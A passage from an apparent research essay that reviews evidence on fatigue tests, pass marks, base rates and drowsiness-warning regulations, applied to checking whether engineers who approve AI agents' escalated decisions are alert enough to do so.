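Results are less consistent for people who have lost less sleep. Arsintescu (2019) reports that airline pilots did worse on the psychomotor vigilance test during early, late and high-workload schedules than at baseline. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* reviews studies of people with specialised training, including 24 naval aviation trainees who lapsed more after one night of four hours' sleep. But nine trained cyclists and triathletes who slept less than five hours a night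 showed no significant increase in lapses until the third night.

A test that detects a sleepless night may miss sleepiness with a medical cause. *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients and their associations with apnea severity* found no association between results on the three-minute test and the severity of patients' sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The researchers suggest three minutes may be too short to detect the sleepiness these patients describe, and they support continuing to use a questionnaire that asks how likely a person is to doze off in everyday situations.

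Knowing how long someone has been awake does not tell us whether they are impaired. Several of Owen and Sherry's participants hardly slowed down on the psychomotor vigilance test over 36 hours awake. The test was wrong about them if the reference standard is lost sleep, but it may have been right if the standard is the ability to do a job. To find out, the researchers would have had to measure how well these participants did a job.

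### Predicting performance on job-like tasks

Benderoth and colleagues found robust correlations between the three-minute test and three of four aviation-related tasks. Correlations with a transport-related task were lower, though mostly significant. These correlations are better evidence than agreement between two reaction tests, because they connect the score with something a pilot or driver might need to do.

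Other researchers have found weaker links. *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving* compared driving with a set of laboratory tests of eye movement, balance and coordination before and after a night without sleep. Few of the changes in test scores matched the changes in driving, either on the road or in a simulator. Only one test, of how smoothly the eyes follow a moving object, correlated significantly with weaving in the simulator, and it did so only when people were rested. It was also the only test that failed to detect the lost sleep. A test can therefore be good at detecting sleep loss and poor at predicting driving, or the reverse.

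Even falling asleep on a task may be hard to predict from lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test. Buckley (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which people took this test and then did a long tracking task. Neither their lapses nor their reaction times correlated significantly with how often they briefly fell asleep while tracking. This matters in jobs where people nod off, such as flying. *A narrative review on in-flight use of consumer sleep technologies* (Devine and Hursh, 2025) cites a survey in which 75% of European pilots reported briefly falling asleep at least once while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks.

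A researcher can also choose a task that more closely resembles the job. In *A pilot study exploring the effects of sleep deprivation*, O'Hagan, Issartel and colleagues (2018) used proxy tasks to test abilities that pilots need and found declines after 16 hours awake. They recommend that later studies use more aviation-specific tasks.

### The luggage-screening experiment

In *Fitness for Duty* (2011), Mathias Basner and Joshua Rubinstein compared the three-minute test with the realistic visual job of searching X-ray images of luggage for threats. They kept 36 healthy people, none of them professional screeners, awake for 34 hours. Every two hours, the participants took the test and searched 200 images. The researchers knew which bags contained threats, so they could score each person's accuracy directly.

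They then found that cut-offs of 11 and 20 lapses best divided the sessions into high, medium and low screening performance. Someone with 20 lapses was slow on roughly a third of the test's signals. Accuracy fell significantly from the sessions with the fewest lapses to the middle group, and again to the sessions with the most.

More lapses went with less accurate screening, but the relationship was much stronger in the group averages than within individuals. When Basner and Rubinstein averaged everyone's results at each time of testing, the correlation between lapses and screening accuracy was −0.913. Within individuals, the correlation averaged only −0.286 and was statistically significant in just nine of the 36 people.

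Averaging makes the relationship look stronger by removing differences between individuals. At 4 a.m., one person may do badly on the reaction test and then screen well, while another does the opposite. Averaging over 36 people largely cancels out these differences and leaves the overnight decline that nearly everyone shows. Lapses and missed threats both follow that pattern, so each would also correlate strongly with hours awake. The correlation of −0.913 therefore cannot show that the test adds anything to knowing how long someone has been awake.

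An employer deciding whether a particular engineer should approve a deletion needs the figure for individuals. A correlation of −0.286 means that lapses account for about 8% of the variation in a person's accuracy. That link is weak, but nine of the 36 people had a significant correlation, and only about two would have by chance if lapses and accuracy were unrelated. Each person had only about 17 sessions, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.48 to reach significance. Some of the other 27 people probably had a real but weaker link that the experiment was too small to confirm.

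Cameras that watch drivers' eyes have also worked better for groups than for individuals. Owen and Sherry describe a study of three commercial devices in which 14 volunteers drove a simulator overnight. The readings were reliable when averaged over several drivers, but they could not validly predict how sleepy an individual felt or how well that person drove.

The practical difference between Basner and Rubinstein's groups was also modest. The best group caught seven more threats in every 100 than the worst group did. An airport would take that difference very seriously, but the worst group still caught most of the threats that the best group would have caught. Replacing a reviewer who fails the test with one who passes would prevent some mistakes, but not most of them.

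The tired screeners worked faster. They may have searched each bag less thoroughly, perhaps to get the task over with. By contrast, the air traffic controllers studied by Drogoul and colleagues had slower reactions and more lapses by the end of a shift, but they missed no more signals than before. The controllers' task was only a reaction test, so it doesn't show how well they handled aircraft. Even so, an AI system can't rely on slow replies alone as a sign of tiredness, because an engineer who approves a deletion in eight seconds may be too tired to read the request properly.

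The 11 and 20 cut-offs need testing on new people before anyone relies on them, because cut-offs that best fit one set of results usually fit the next set less well. Basner and Rubinstein called for trials with professional screeners at work. Professionals have more practice and more at stake, so they could compensate better for lost sleep. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues later gave the short test to air medical crews during their shifts (*Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, 2023).

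### Whether lapses predict complex judgement

Searching 200 bags is much like approving a long series of routine requests from an agent. The work is repetitive, most items are harmless, and a moment's inattention can let a bad one through. The 4 a.m. deletion is different because the engineer has to understand what the agent has done, notice anything that has changed since the plan was made, and weigh the harm of deleting the records against the harm of waiting.

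Sleep loss impairs simple attention much more than reasoning. Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010). Sleep loss worsened lapses in simple attention by about 0.78 standard deviations. It reduced accuracy on reasoning tests by only about 0.13, too little to distinguish from no effect. A tired person could therefore fail a lapse test and still solve a logic problem about as well as usual.

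Standard reasoning tests leave out much of what makes decisions hard. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten people play a realistic marketing game, once after normal sleep and once during 36 hours awake. Players had to keep revising their plans as new information arrived. They also took a critical reasoning test on written passages, to check whether they could still understand what they read.

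Sleep loss did not affect performance on the reasoning test, but the players' performance in the game collapsed after 32 to 36 hours awake. They repeated mistakes, stuck to earlier plans and had trouble recognising that the situation had changed. Ten people is a small sample, and most on-call engineers will not have been awake that long. But the result suggests that a tired engineer reviewing an agent's work may understand every sentence of a request and still approve a plan that made sense at 6 p.m. but no longer does.

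A simpler experiment isolated the same difficulty. In *Feedback Blunting*, Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues (2015) had 26 people learn from feedback which numbers to respond to and which to ignore, and then reversed the rule. Half of them stayed awake for 62 hours. The sleep-deprived people had great trouble adapting to the reversal, and their bodies reacted less to the feedback. Whitney and colleagues suggest that tired people may notice an error without it affecting their next choice enough.

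Diagnosis also suffers when doctors work very long shifts. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for first-year doctors in intensive care. On the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, the doctors made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors as on the schedule without them. Because the study compared schedules, it supports limiting hours more directly than it supports testing individuals.

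A lapse test can protect complex decisions only if the people who lapse most are also the ones who reason worst or fail to adapt. Two abilities can both decline after a night without sleep, but in different people. *Procedural performance following sleep deprivation remains impaired despite extended practice* gives an example from a learnt skill, tapping a sequence with the fingers. Sleep loss impaired both tapping and vigilance, but the correlation between the two impairments was only 0.23. In a later session it was 0.4, just short of significance. The experiment had fewer than 20 people, so it can't rule out a moderate link.

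Performing a finger sequence is also very different from making a decision about customer records. But the result is a reason not to assume that an engineer who still has fast reactions has kept every other ability. Until someone shows a link within individuals, a good lapse score is evidence that an engineer is awake and can pay attention for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence that the engineer will notice that the plan has gone wrong.

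### Validating a check for people who review AI agents

Even industries with long experience of fatigue lack a standard procedure for validating new measures. According to Devine and Hursh, the UN's aviation agency accepts that new ways of measuring sleep and fatigue may be valuable once validated for aviation, but neither it nor other aviation authorities have clearly set out how to validate a new measure of sleep. The designer of a readiness check for AI reviewers could start from the luggage-screening experiment and replace the bags with an agent's requests.

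The designer would first need a large set of requests with known right answers. Some would contain a planted fault, such as the wrong database or a missing backup. In others, new information would arrive halfway through and make a sensible plan unsafe, because Harrison and Horne's players failed in that situation. Faults would have to be rare enough that reviewers do not expect one in every request, since they would not expect that at work.

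That makes the trial large. Suppose rested reviewers catch 80% of faults and tired ones catch 73%, the same seven-point gap as in the luggage experiment. If every judgement were independent, the designer would need about 570 faulty requests reviewed in each state to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If one request in 20 were faulty, reviewers would have to judge more than 11,000 requests in each state. A larger gap could be detected with fewer requests.

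The participants should be the people who will do the reviewing, tested in the states they will be in when they do it. An engineer just woken by a page is in a different state from a volunteer who has been up all night. *Sleep Inertia in Aviation* (Sauvet, 2024) reviews this problem for pilots who must perform safety-critical tasks soon after waking. Engineers would need to take the check on their own phones straight after a real page, then judge a request at once. Some reviewers should also take it late in a shift, after approving dozens of harmless requests.

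People may behave differently when they know they are in a trial. Devine and Hursh give the example of an airline that uses sleep trackers to show that a long flight schedule is safe. If pilots can see their own data, they may sleep better than usual during the trial, and the airline learns only about the best case. A designer could reduce this problem by running the trial for months and hiding the scores from reviewers until it ends.

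The designer should ask whether the same person makes more mistakes after a bad score than after a good one. The check should also predict mistakes better than the time of day and hours awake do, since an employer can find those out without a test. The designer should choose the cut-off using one group of reviewers and test it on another.

Later changes can undo a successful validation. Devine and Hursh note that makers of sleep trackers can update their algorithms at any time, so results from different years may not be comparable. An agent can change too. If a new version writes longer or more persuasive requests, reviewers may miss more faults even if their reaction times are the same. The designer would then have to repeat at least part of the trial.

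Finally, the designer would have to test whether using the check prevents mistakes. A company could have reviewers take the check before a randomly chosen subset of escalated decisions, then compare wrong approvals, wrong refusals and delays with and without it. A check that predicts errors could still fail to prevent them if it wakes people to press a button for three minutes and leaves them less time to read the request.

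## Setting the pass mark: missed impairment, false alarms and base rates

Even a check that predicts mistakes well needs a pass mark. A stricter mark catches more impaired people but also stops more people who are fit to decide. Before choosing a mark, an employer should work out what share of the people it stops will be impaired. That share depends heavily on how common impairment is among those who take the check.

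Suppose a company runs 10,000 checks with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table gives the results at three base rates.

| Base rate | Impaired people | Caught | Missed | Fit people flagged | Share of flagged people who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 82% |

At a base rate of 2%, the test catches 180 of the 200 impaired people but also flags 490 fit ones, so only about 27% of the people it flags are impaired. The last column is the positive predictive value, and the formula for it is

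positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

As a guess, the lowest base rate might describe engineers at their desks at 2 p.m. and the highest, engineers just woken at 4 a.m. Most failing scores would then be false alarms in the afternoon but correct at night. A pass would also be less reassuring at night, when about one in 39 people who passed would be impaired, compared with one in 1,900 in the afternoon.

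The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of lie detectors to screen staff at US security agencies and treated base rates as a central problem. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than any it expected to see in the field. Of those who failed, 95% to 99.5% would be innocent. If 10,000 criminal suspects took the same test and half of them were guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty. The council concluded that the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or where the agency set the threshold.

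### Putting a cost on each mistake

An employer can compare pass marks by giving each kind of mistake a cost. A missed case costs the extra harm that an impaired person does compared with whoever would otherwise have decided. A false alarm costs a needless delay. The expected cost of one check is

base rate × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a delay.

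The best pass mark minimizes this total. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests* uses an equivalent formula to choose a cut-off for tuberculosis tests in cattle.

The next table applies the formula to three invented pass marks for one test, again with 10,000 checks and a base rate of 2%. The last three columns give the total harm, counting each needless delay as 1 unit.

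| Pass mark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | Fit people flagged | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 50 | Total if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 99% | 60 | 98 | **398** | 3,098 | 12,098 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 20 | 490 | 590 | **1,490** | 4,490 |
| Strict | 97% | 80% | 6 | 1,960 | 1,990 | 2,260 | **3,160** |

Moving from the middle mark to the strict one catches 14 more impaired people and delays 1,470 more fit ones. That is 105 needless delays for each extra catch, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 105 times as much harm as a delay. At a base rate of 20%, the same change causes fewer than nine needless delays per extra catch. An employer could therefore justify a stricter mark at 4 a.m., when more people are impaired, than at 2 p.m. for the same decision.

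A similar rule applies to one person's score. If the chance that the person is impaired is *p*, relying on them has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss, and stopping them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a delay. The employer should stop the person when

*p* > cost of a delay ÷ (cost of a delay + cost of a miss).

If missing an impairment is five times as harmful as a needless delay, the AI should delay the handover when the chance of impairment is above 17%. If it is 50 times as harmful, the limit is 2%. When the decision is whether to delete customer records, even a small chance of impairment is enough reason to stop. During a cyberattack, a delay may be nearly as harmful as a bad decision, which raises the limit towards 50%.

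The best thresholds in real data can be close to those the formula gives. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism-screening software, found that the best threshold was a predicted probability of 0.48 when a miss and a false alarm counted equally, 0.34 when a miss counted twice as much and 0.14 when it counted five times as much. The formula gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. When a miss counted ten times as much, the best threshold caught every case, but 59% of the people flagged were false alarms.

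Many researchers avoid naming costs by choosing the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a method called the Youden index. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this method has a cost ratio hidden in it. To see why, plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible pass mark. The cheapest mark is where the slope of the curve equals

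[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a delay ÷ cost of a miss].

The Youden index always picks the point where the slope is 1. It therefore gives the best pass mark only if a miss is (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate times as bad as a delay, which is 49 times at a base rate of 2% and four times at 20%. An employer who used the index would be accepting that ratio without having chosen it. The luggage-screening cut-offs of 11 and 20 lapses were likewise based on performance alone, without considering how bad either error would be.

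The company that sells the test often chooses the pass mark. Gilliland and Schlegel (1993), in *Readiness to Perform Testing*, a review for the US aviation regulator, warned that this can leave the employer with no say in how much risk to take. They found that the pass mark was often set at an "almost arbitrary" 1.5 or 2 standard deviations from the person's usual score. If scores follow a bell curve and only worse-than-usual scores can fail, a fit person fails 6.7% of the time with the first mark and 2.3% with the second, which is about 15 or five false alarms over 220 working days. The employer can't work out from these rates alone how many impaired people the test will catch.

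### Twelve errors in an air ambulance company

Mollicone and colleagues report how PHI Health, a US air ambulance company, introduced a pass mark for its crews. Five of the study's nine authors worked for Pulsar Informatics, which makes the test, and the other four worked for PHI Health. The data are not public, for commercial reasons.

Between January 2019 and August 2020, 1,061 staff took the three-minute psychomotor vigilance test 100,674 times on iPads. They were told to take it within 30 minutes of starting a shift, within 30 minutes of finishing one, and after any patient flight between midnight and 6 a.m. Each lapse or false start counted as an error, and 12 errors counted as a failure.

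The researchers chose 12 because fit adults in ordinary working conditions would not normally make that many errors. They describe eight to 11 errors as roughly what people make on night duty, after more than 16 hours awake, after five days with four hours in bed each night, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04%. *Alcohol concentration*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars US commercial drivers from working at that alcohol level. A flight nurse could therefore pass while reacting about as badly as a driver whose blood alcohol level legally bars them from working.

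After exclusions, 95,493 tests remained, and 2.1% of them were failures. The rate varied with the person's job and when they took the test.

| Group of tests | Number of tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 40,883 | 0.8% |
| Mechanics | 7,651 | 1.6% |
| Flight paramedics | 19,596 | 2.8% |
| Flight nurses | 15,142 | 3.5% |
| Control-centre staff | 6,502 | 4.2% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 8,557 | 2.8% |
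| All other hours | 86,936 | 2.1% |
| Start of shift | 56,947 | 2.0% |
| During a shift | 6,938 | 3.7% |
| End of shift | 31,608 | 2.1% |

Mollicone and colleagues attribute the differences between jobs largely to working hours. Pilots usually worked 12-hour shifts, while nurses and paramedics usually worked 24-hour shifts and often had second jobs. Working hours can't be the whole explanation, because control-centre staff also worked 12-hour shifts and failed most often. The researchers had no data on age or sex, both of which affect scores. They also counted every test separately, and one person could contribute as many as 560, so a few people who always score badly could explain part of a difference between jobs.

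The 2.1% failure rate excludes two groups of tests, which affects how an employer should read it. Staff failed 10.6% of their first two attempts, five times the overall rate, so the researchers treated those attempts as practice. They also dropped about 3,100 tests, 3.1% of the total, as poor-quality data, for example because the person had more than 30 false starts or took more than a second to respond on average. There were only 2,051 recorded failures. Some of the people whose tests were dropped had probably put the iPad down to talk to a colleague, but others may have been too sleepy to do the test. If all the poor-quality tests had counted as failures, the failure rate would have been about 5%.

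PHI Health planned to introduce the test in two phases. All the published data come from the first, in which staff saw their results at once and could take themselves off duty under existing rules, but the company took no other action. Pulsar's clients usually spend six to 18 months on this phase, to see whether the pass mark makes sense and how often they will have to act on it. In the second phase, PHI Health meant to respond to every failure, for instance by replacing the person or closing the base for an hour or more to let them rest.

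Measuring first let the company estimate the disruption before anyone lost a shift. There were about two failures a day across the company at the start of shifts, which the researchers considered acceptable. But the first phase could not show whether resting people who failed would prevent accidents, and the study did not compare scores with how well people flew or treated patients.

Pulsar, the company that makes the test, has since advertised a much lower failure rate for rested people. Its finance chief, who co-wrote the study, claims that about one person in 1,000 fails after seven to nine hours' sleep with no other risk factors (van Wollen (2023), in *Sleep Duration Is a Key Factor in Predicting On-Duty Alertness*). In the published study, 15 in 1,000 tests taken after that much sleep were failures. He says that noise and interruptions can raise the rate, and some of the crew no doubt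 had other reasons to be tired. An employer planning for ordinary workplaces should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

### What the failures reveal about short sleep

At the start of each shift, staff also reported how long they had slept in the previous 24 hours. In 951 cases they reported less than four hours, and they failed 43 of those tests (4.5%). They passed about 98% of the other 55,996 start-of-shift tests.

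The test's sensitivity of 4.5% and specificity of 98% apply only to detecting short sleep. It does this very poorly, and an employer would do better to ask people how long they slept. Of the 1,133 people who failed at the start of a shift, only 43 (3.8%) had slept less than four hours, compared with 1.7% of everyone tested.

But a short night does not always impair people. In *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*, a laboratory study of young men, lapses did not change significantly in those who were less vulnerable to sleep loss. These differences also last. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, volunteers who lapsed more than others during one period of at least 26 hours awake tended to do so again during a second. Some of the 908 crew members who passed after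 a short night may have been able to work. Others may have misreported their sleep, and the most tired may have taken themselves off duty without taking the test.

The figures still limit the share of impaired people the test could have caught. Even if all 43 people who failed were impaired, the test caught 90% of impaired people only if there were no more than 48 of them, or 5% of the 951 people in the group. If half the group was impaired, it caught at most 9% of them. Nobody knows the true share, but it would be surprising if only 5% were impaired after less than four hours' sleep.

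The false-alarm rate can't have been much above 2%, since only 2.1% of all the tests were failures and most crew members were presumably fit to work. The National Research Council uses the word "friendly" for a threshold like this, which stops few innocent people but misses many of those it is meant to catch. It may still deter some people from turning up unfit, but the council warned that passing an imperfect test can create a false sense of security.

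### One pass mark for everyone, or one for each person

PHI Health applied the same pass mark of 12 errors to all staff. Makers of other tests compare people with their own earlier scores. Predictive Safety's *How to choose worker alertness testing in 2026* argues that normal reaction times differ between workers, such as a 25-year-old warehouse worker and a 55-year-old truck driver, even when neither is tired. The company sells a test that builds a personal baseline, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but laboratory medicine offers some support for it.

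Doctors face the same choice with blood tests. They can calculate an index of individuality by dividing how much one person's results vary by how much results differ between people. According to *The Future of Tumor Markers*, a value below 0.6 indicates marked differences between individuals, and population-wide limits can then mislead. A result can be normal for the population but abnormal for that patient. Dorrian and colleagues found that stable differences between people explain about 89% of the variation in rested lapse counts, which gives an index of about 0.35. That favours personal baselines, though it comes from only nine people.

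Those nine people took the ten-minute test, and Antler and colleagues' doubts about baselines from the three-minute test apply here. In one of their two groups, lapses on the short and long tests correlated at 0.44 to 0.59 over the whole experiment, but at only 0.15 to 0.32 during recovery from sleep loss.

The false alarm rate also depends on how many earlier tests the employer uses to estimate a person's average. Suppose that someone's rested scores follow a bell curve and the employer sets the pass mark two standard deviations worse than the person's average. If the employer knows the true average, the person fails 2.3% of the time when rested. If the employer estimates the average from four earlier tests, rested people fail 3.7% of the time on average, and with only one earlier test, 7.9%. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* likewise argues that a single first eye scan is not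 a reliable record of a patient's normal state.

Predictive Safety says its baselines come from a worker's first few tests. At the air ambulance company, the first two attempts were by far the worst, so a baseline that included them would make people look slower than they are. An impaired person could then score badly and still seem normal. An employer should discard the practice attempts and collect perhaps 20 tests on ordinary days, which would bring the failure rate in the example down to about 2.6%. If the baseline keeps updating and an engineer sleeps five hours a night for months, the engineer's tired scores will gradually become the standard.

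Gilliland and Schlegel point out that personal pass marks can also be unfair. In their example, worker A usually scores far above the group's average and worker B far below it. One day A does much worse than usual and fails twice, while B scores as usual and passes. The employer sends A home and lets B work, even though A's score is still much better than B's. If the test predicts how well people do the job, A may well be the safer choice.

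One possible defence is that A's drop reflects a loss of judgement that would show only in an emergency. Gilliland and Schlegel take it seriously but offer no data to decide between the two views. The evidence on sleep loss and flexible thinking gives some reason to take it seriously too.

Basing personal pass marks on how much each person's results vary also favours erratic people. Two engineers might both average three lapses when rested, but the steady one has a standard deviation of one lapse and the erratic one has a standard deviation of three. If each pass mark is two standard deviations above the average, the steady engineer fails with more than five lapses, while the erratic one can have up to nine and still pass.

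A reasonable compromise is to set one upper limit for everyone and add a personal mark for people with enough earlier tests. The common limit would stop the erratic engineer, and the personal mark would catch an unusual decline in someone who is normally fast. Two ways to fail produce more false alarms than one, so each mark would have to be somewhat more lenient than if the employer used it alone.

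### A warning band between pass and fail

A single pass mark gives someone with 11 errors the same result as someone with none. At PHI Health, 4.6% of tests had eight to 11 errors, and the company planned to advise those people about getting enough sleep. Failing them instead would have raised the failure rate from 2.1% to about 6.8%.

US alcohol rules set firmer consequences for the middle band. Truck drivers fail at 0.04%, but under *Other alcohol-related conduct* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a driver between 0.02% and 0.04% must also stop work until the next scheduled shift, and for at least 24 hours. The employer may take no other action under those rules based on that result alone. Public transport workers have more flexible rules, in another section of the Code with the same title. They can return as soon as they test below 0.02%, or at their next shift if it starts at least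 eight hours later.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a stricter alcohol limit for workers at US nuclear plants the longer they have been at work. Under the NRC's *Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol* (2008), a worker fails at 0.04% on arrival, at 0.03% after an hour and at 0.02% after two hours. The likely reason is that the body breaks down alcohol over time, so a worker with 0.02% after two hours probably arrived with more. After three hours, a reading from 0.01% up to 0.02% counts as negative, but the worker can't return to duty until someone has assessed their fitness. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Alcohol Testing* adds that a plant may also keep out a worker who arrives with 0.03%, even though that is not a positive result.

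These rules separate whether someone broke the rules from whether they should work now. A readiness check could do the same, since a tired engineer has usually done nothing wrong.

The cost rule can set both the lower and upper limits of a warning band. If a bad approval costs 100 times as much as a ten-minute pause, the pause is worthwhile once the chance of impairment exceeds about 1%. If waking a colleague costs ten times as much as the pause, the employer should wake one only when the chance exceeds about 9%. Between those limits, the engineer could pause and retake the test.

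### Retesting people who fail

For nuclear plants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining the need for a confirmatory test for alcohol* requires a second test if the first reading is 0.02% or higher. Because only people who fail the first test take another, the second test can correct false alarms but not misses.

Suppose the employer uses the original test, at a base rate of 2%, but stops a person only if they fail twice. If the two results are independent, false alarms drop from 490 to about 25 in 10,000 checks. The number of impaired people caught also falls, from 180 to 162, but the share of stopped people who are impaired rises from 27% to 87%.

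The two results are unlikely to be independent, because a fit person who failed on a slow phone will probably fail on it again. If half the fit people who fail once fail again, 245 false alarms remain and only 40% of those stopped are impaired. Switching to another device or a quieter room would make the second test more useful.

The employer also has to limit the number of attempts, because an impaired person with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Gilliland and Schlegel ask whether one retest is enough and suggest that several trials, or a different test, might be better. The best rule for combining results depends on the costs and the base rate. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* compares medical rules that require all, any one or a majority of the tests to be positive, and finds that the best choice changes with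 how common the disease is and how the benefits of treatment compare with its costs.

The timing of the retest also matters when someone has just woken up. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, the control group averaged 2.0 more lapses five minutes after waking, and 1.3 more after 20 minutes, than after 55 minutes. An engineer who fails five minutes after being woken by a page could retest immediately to rule out a distraction or a faulty phone, but may have to wait most of an hour to find out whether the grogginess has passed.

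## How cars check the driver before and during a handover

A car that drives itself on the motorway sometimes has to return control to a person who has been watching a film. This is one of the closest parallels to an AI agent that stops and passes a decision to an engineer. Regulators have had to define when a driver is ready, how long the driver has to respond and what the car does if nobody takes the wheel.

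In an ordinary car the driver is already in control, so the car only has to warn a drowsy driver. The rules for these warnings set a minimum detection rate, but the rules for handovers do not.

### Warning a drowsy driver

Since July 2024, nearly every new car, van, bus and lorry sold in the EU has needed a drowsiness warning system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) defines drowsiness by the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point self-rating. The system must warn the driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7, when the driver is sleepy but can stay awake without effort.

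Most of these systems detect drowsiness from how the car is driven rather than by observing the driver directly. A drowsy person makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. These signs are hard to detect in town traffic, so the system only has to switch on automatically above 70 km/h. Drivers can silence the warnings for a trip but can't turn off the monitoring.

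The Commission reasoned that no programmable machine could imitate a drowsy driver well enough to test the system fully. The manufacturer therefore runs a trial with people and gives the results to the approval authority. The trial needs at least ten participants who resemble the vehicle's intended drivers, for example by holding the right licence, and who did not help develop the system. They drive in a simulator or on a real road, where there must be a safety backup such as a second driver with double pedals.

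After training on the scale, participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the warnings during the trial, since a loud chime could wake a driver up before the next rating. The manufacturer then compares the ratings with the times when the system would have warned the driver.

| What happens in the trial | How it counts |
|---|---|
| The system warns, and the rating just before or just after is 7 or higher | True positive, and that test ends |
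| The system warns, but the driver is not drowsy | False positive |
| No warning, and the ratings run 7, 8, 8 | False negative, meaning a miss |
| No warning, and the ratings run 7, 8, 7 | True negative, recorded as an outlier |
| No warning, and the ratings run 7, 8, 6 | Excluded, because the ratings look unreliable |

This method of counting favours the manufacturer, because a warning at level 7 counts as a success but failing to warn at that level does not count as a miss.

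The manufacturer calculates each participant's sensitivity and averages the results. The average must be above 40%, or 35% if the trial took place on an open road. Alternatively, the lower end of a 90% confidence interval must be above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. The Commission prefers the second option because it makes it harder for a system to pass by working well for some drivers and badly for others. Under either option, a system can miss more than half of drowsy episodes and still go on sale. The Commission said it wanted a level that was "realistic and attainable" with immature technology.

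The regulation sets no minimum specificity. Manufacturers must design the system to avoid or minimise errors, and the annex defines false positives, but neither pass criterion uses them. A system that warned every driver every few minutes would score 100% and meet both criteria. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for a UK government agency, that drivers who get too many false warnings may switch them off, and then the system detects nothing.

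Ten participants are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If each has one drowsy episode, the system must detect at least five of the ten to average more than 40%. A system with a true sensitivity of 30% would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 50% would fail about 38% of the time.

In March 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules turned the EU regulation into an international one, UN Regulation 182. It aims to reduce crashes related to fatigue, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records a vote of 35 to zero. A year earlier, Deans and colleagues wrote that the first version was planned to be no stricter than the EU's, and suggested that later amendments might limit false alarms.

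The forum adopted a companion regulation on distraction by the same margin, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). This regulation also follows an EU model, set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). The EU version requires the car to warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at 20 km/h or more. The approval test can use a single driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard.

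### Whether drivers can judge their own sleepiness

The drowsiness trial uses drivers' opinions of their own state as its reference standard, which is doubtful because drivers can misjudge their alertness on long, dull drives. In *Drivers' misjudgement of vigilance state during prolonged monotonous daytime driving* (2009), Eike Schmidt, Michael Schrauf and colleagues had people drive on a real road and rate themselves every 20 minutes. Reaction times, brain activity and heart rate all indicated that the drivers' alertness kept falling, but after about three hours the drivers reported feeling more alert.

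Mistakes like this make a warning system look better than it is. If a driver is struggling to stay awake but reports a 6, the trial counts the lack of a warning as correct instead of as a miss.

Some evidence also supports self-ratings. Michael Ingre, Torbjörn Åkerstedt and colleagues had ten shift workers drive a simulator after a night shift and after a normal night's sleep (*Subjective sleepiness and accident risk avoiding the ecological fallacy*, 2006). They compared each driver with himself or herself, and the risk of the car leaving its lane rose steeply as the driver's sleepiness rating approached the top of the scale.

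Manufacturers can replace the self-rating with brain recordings, the share of time the eyes are closed, or video that at least three sleep experts score independently. But they must show that their threshold is equivalent to level 8 on the KSS, so even the objective measures still depend on a self-rating.

Deans and colleagues describe a Chinese standard that avoids self-ratings. A robot sits in the driver's seat and acts out behaviours such as closing its eyes, yawning and using a phone, and the system must achieve at least 95% detection and accuracy. Nobody can dispute whether the robot's eyes were closed, but the test shows only that a camera recognises closed eyes, and a warning given after a driver's eyes close may come too late.

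The KSS seems a reasonable standard for sleepiness that builds up over a night drive, but a weaker one for sleepiness during hours of monotonous daytime driving. A company whose staff review an AI agent's requests all afternoon should give more weight to the daytime case.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

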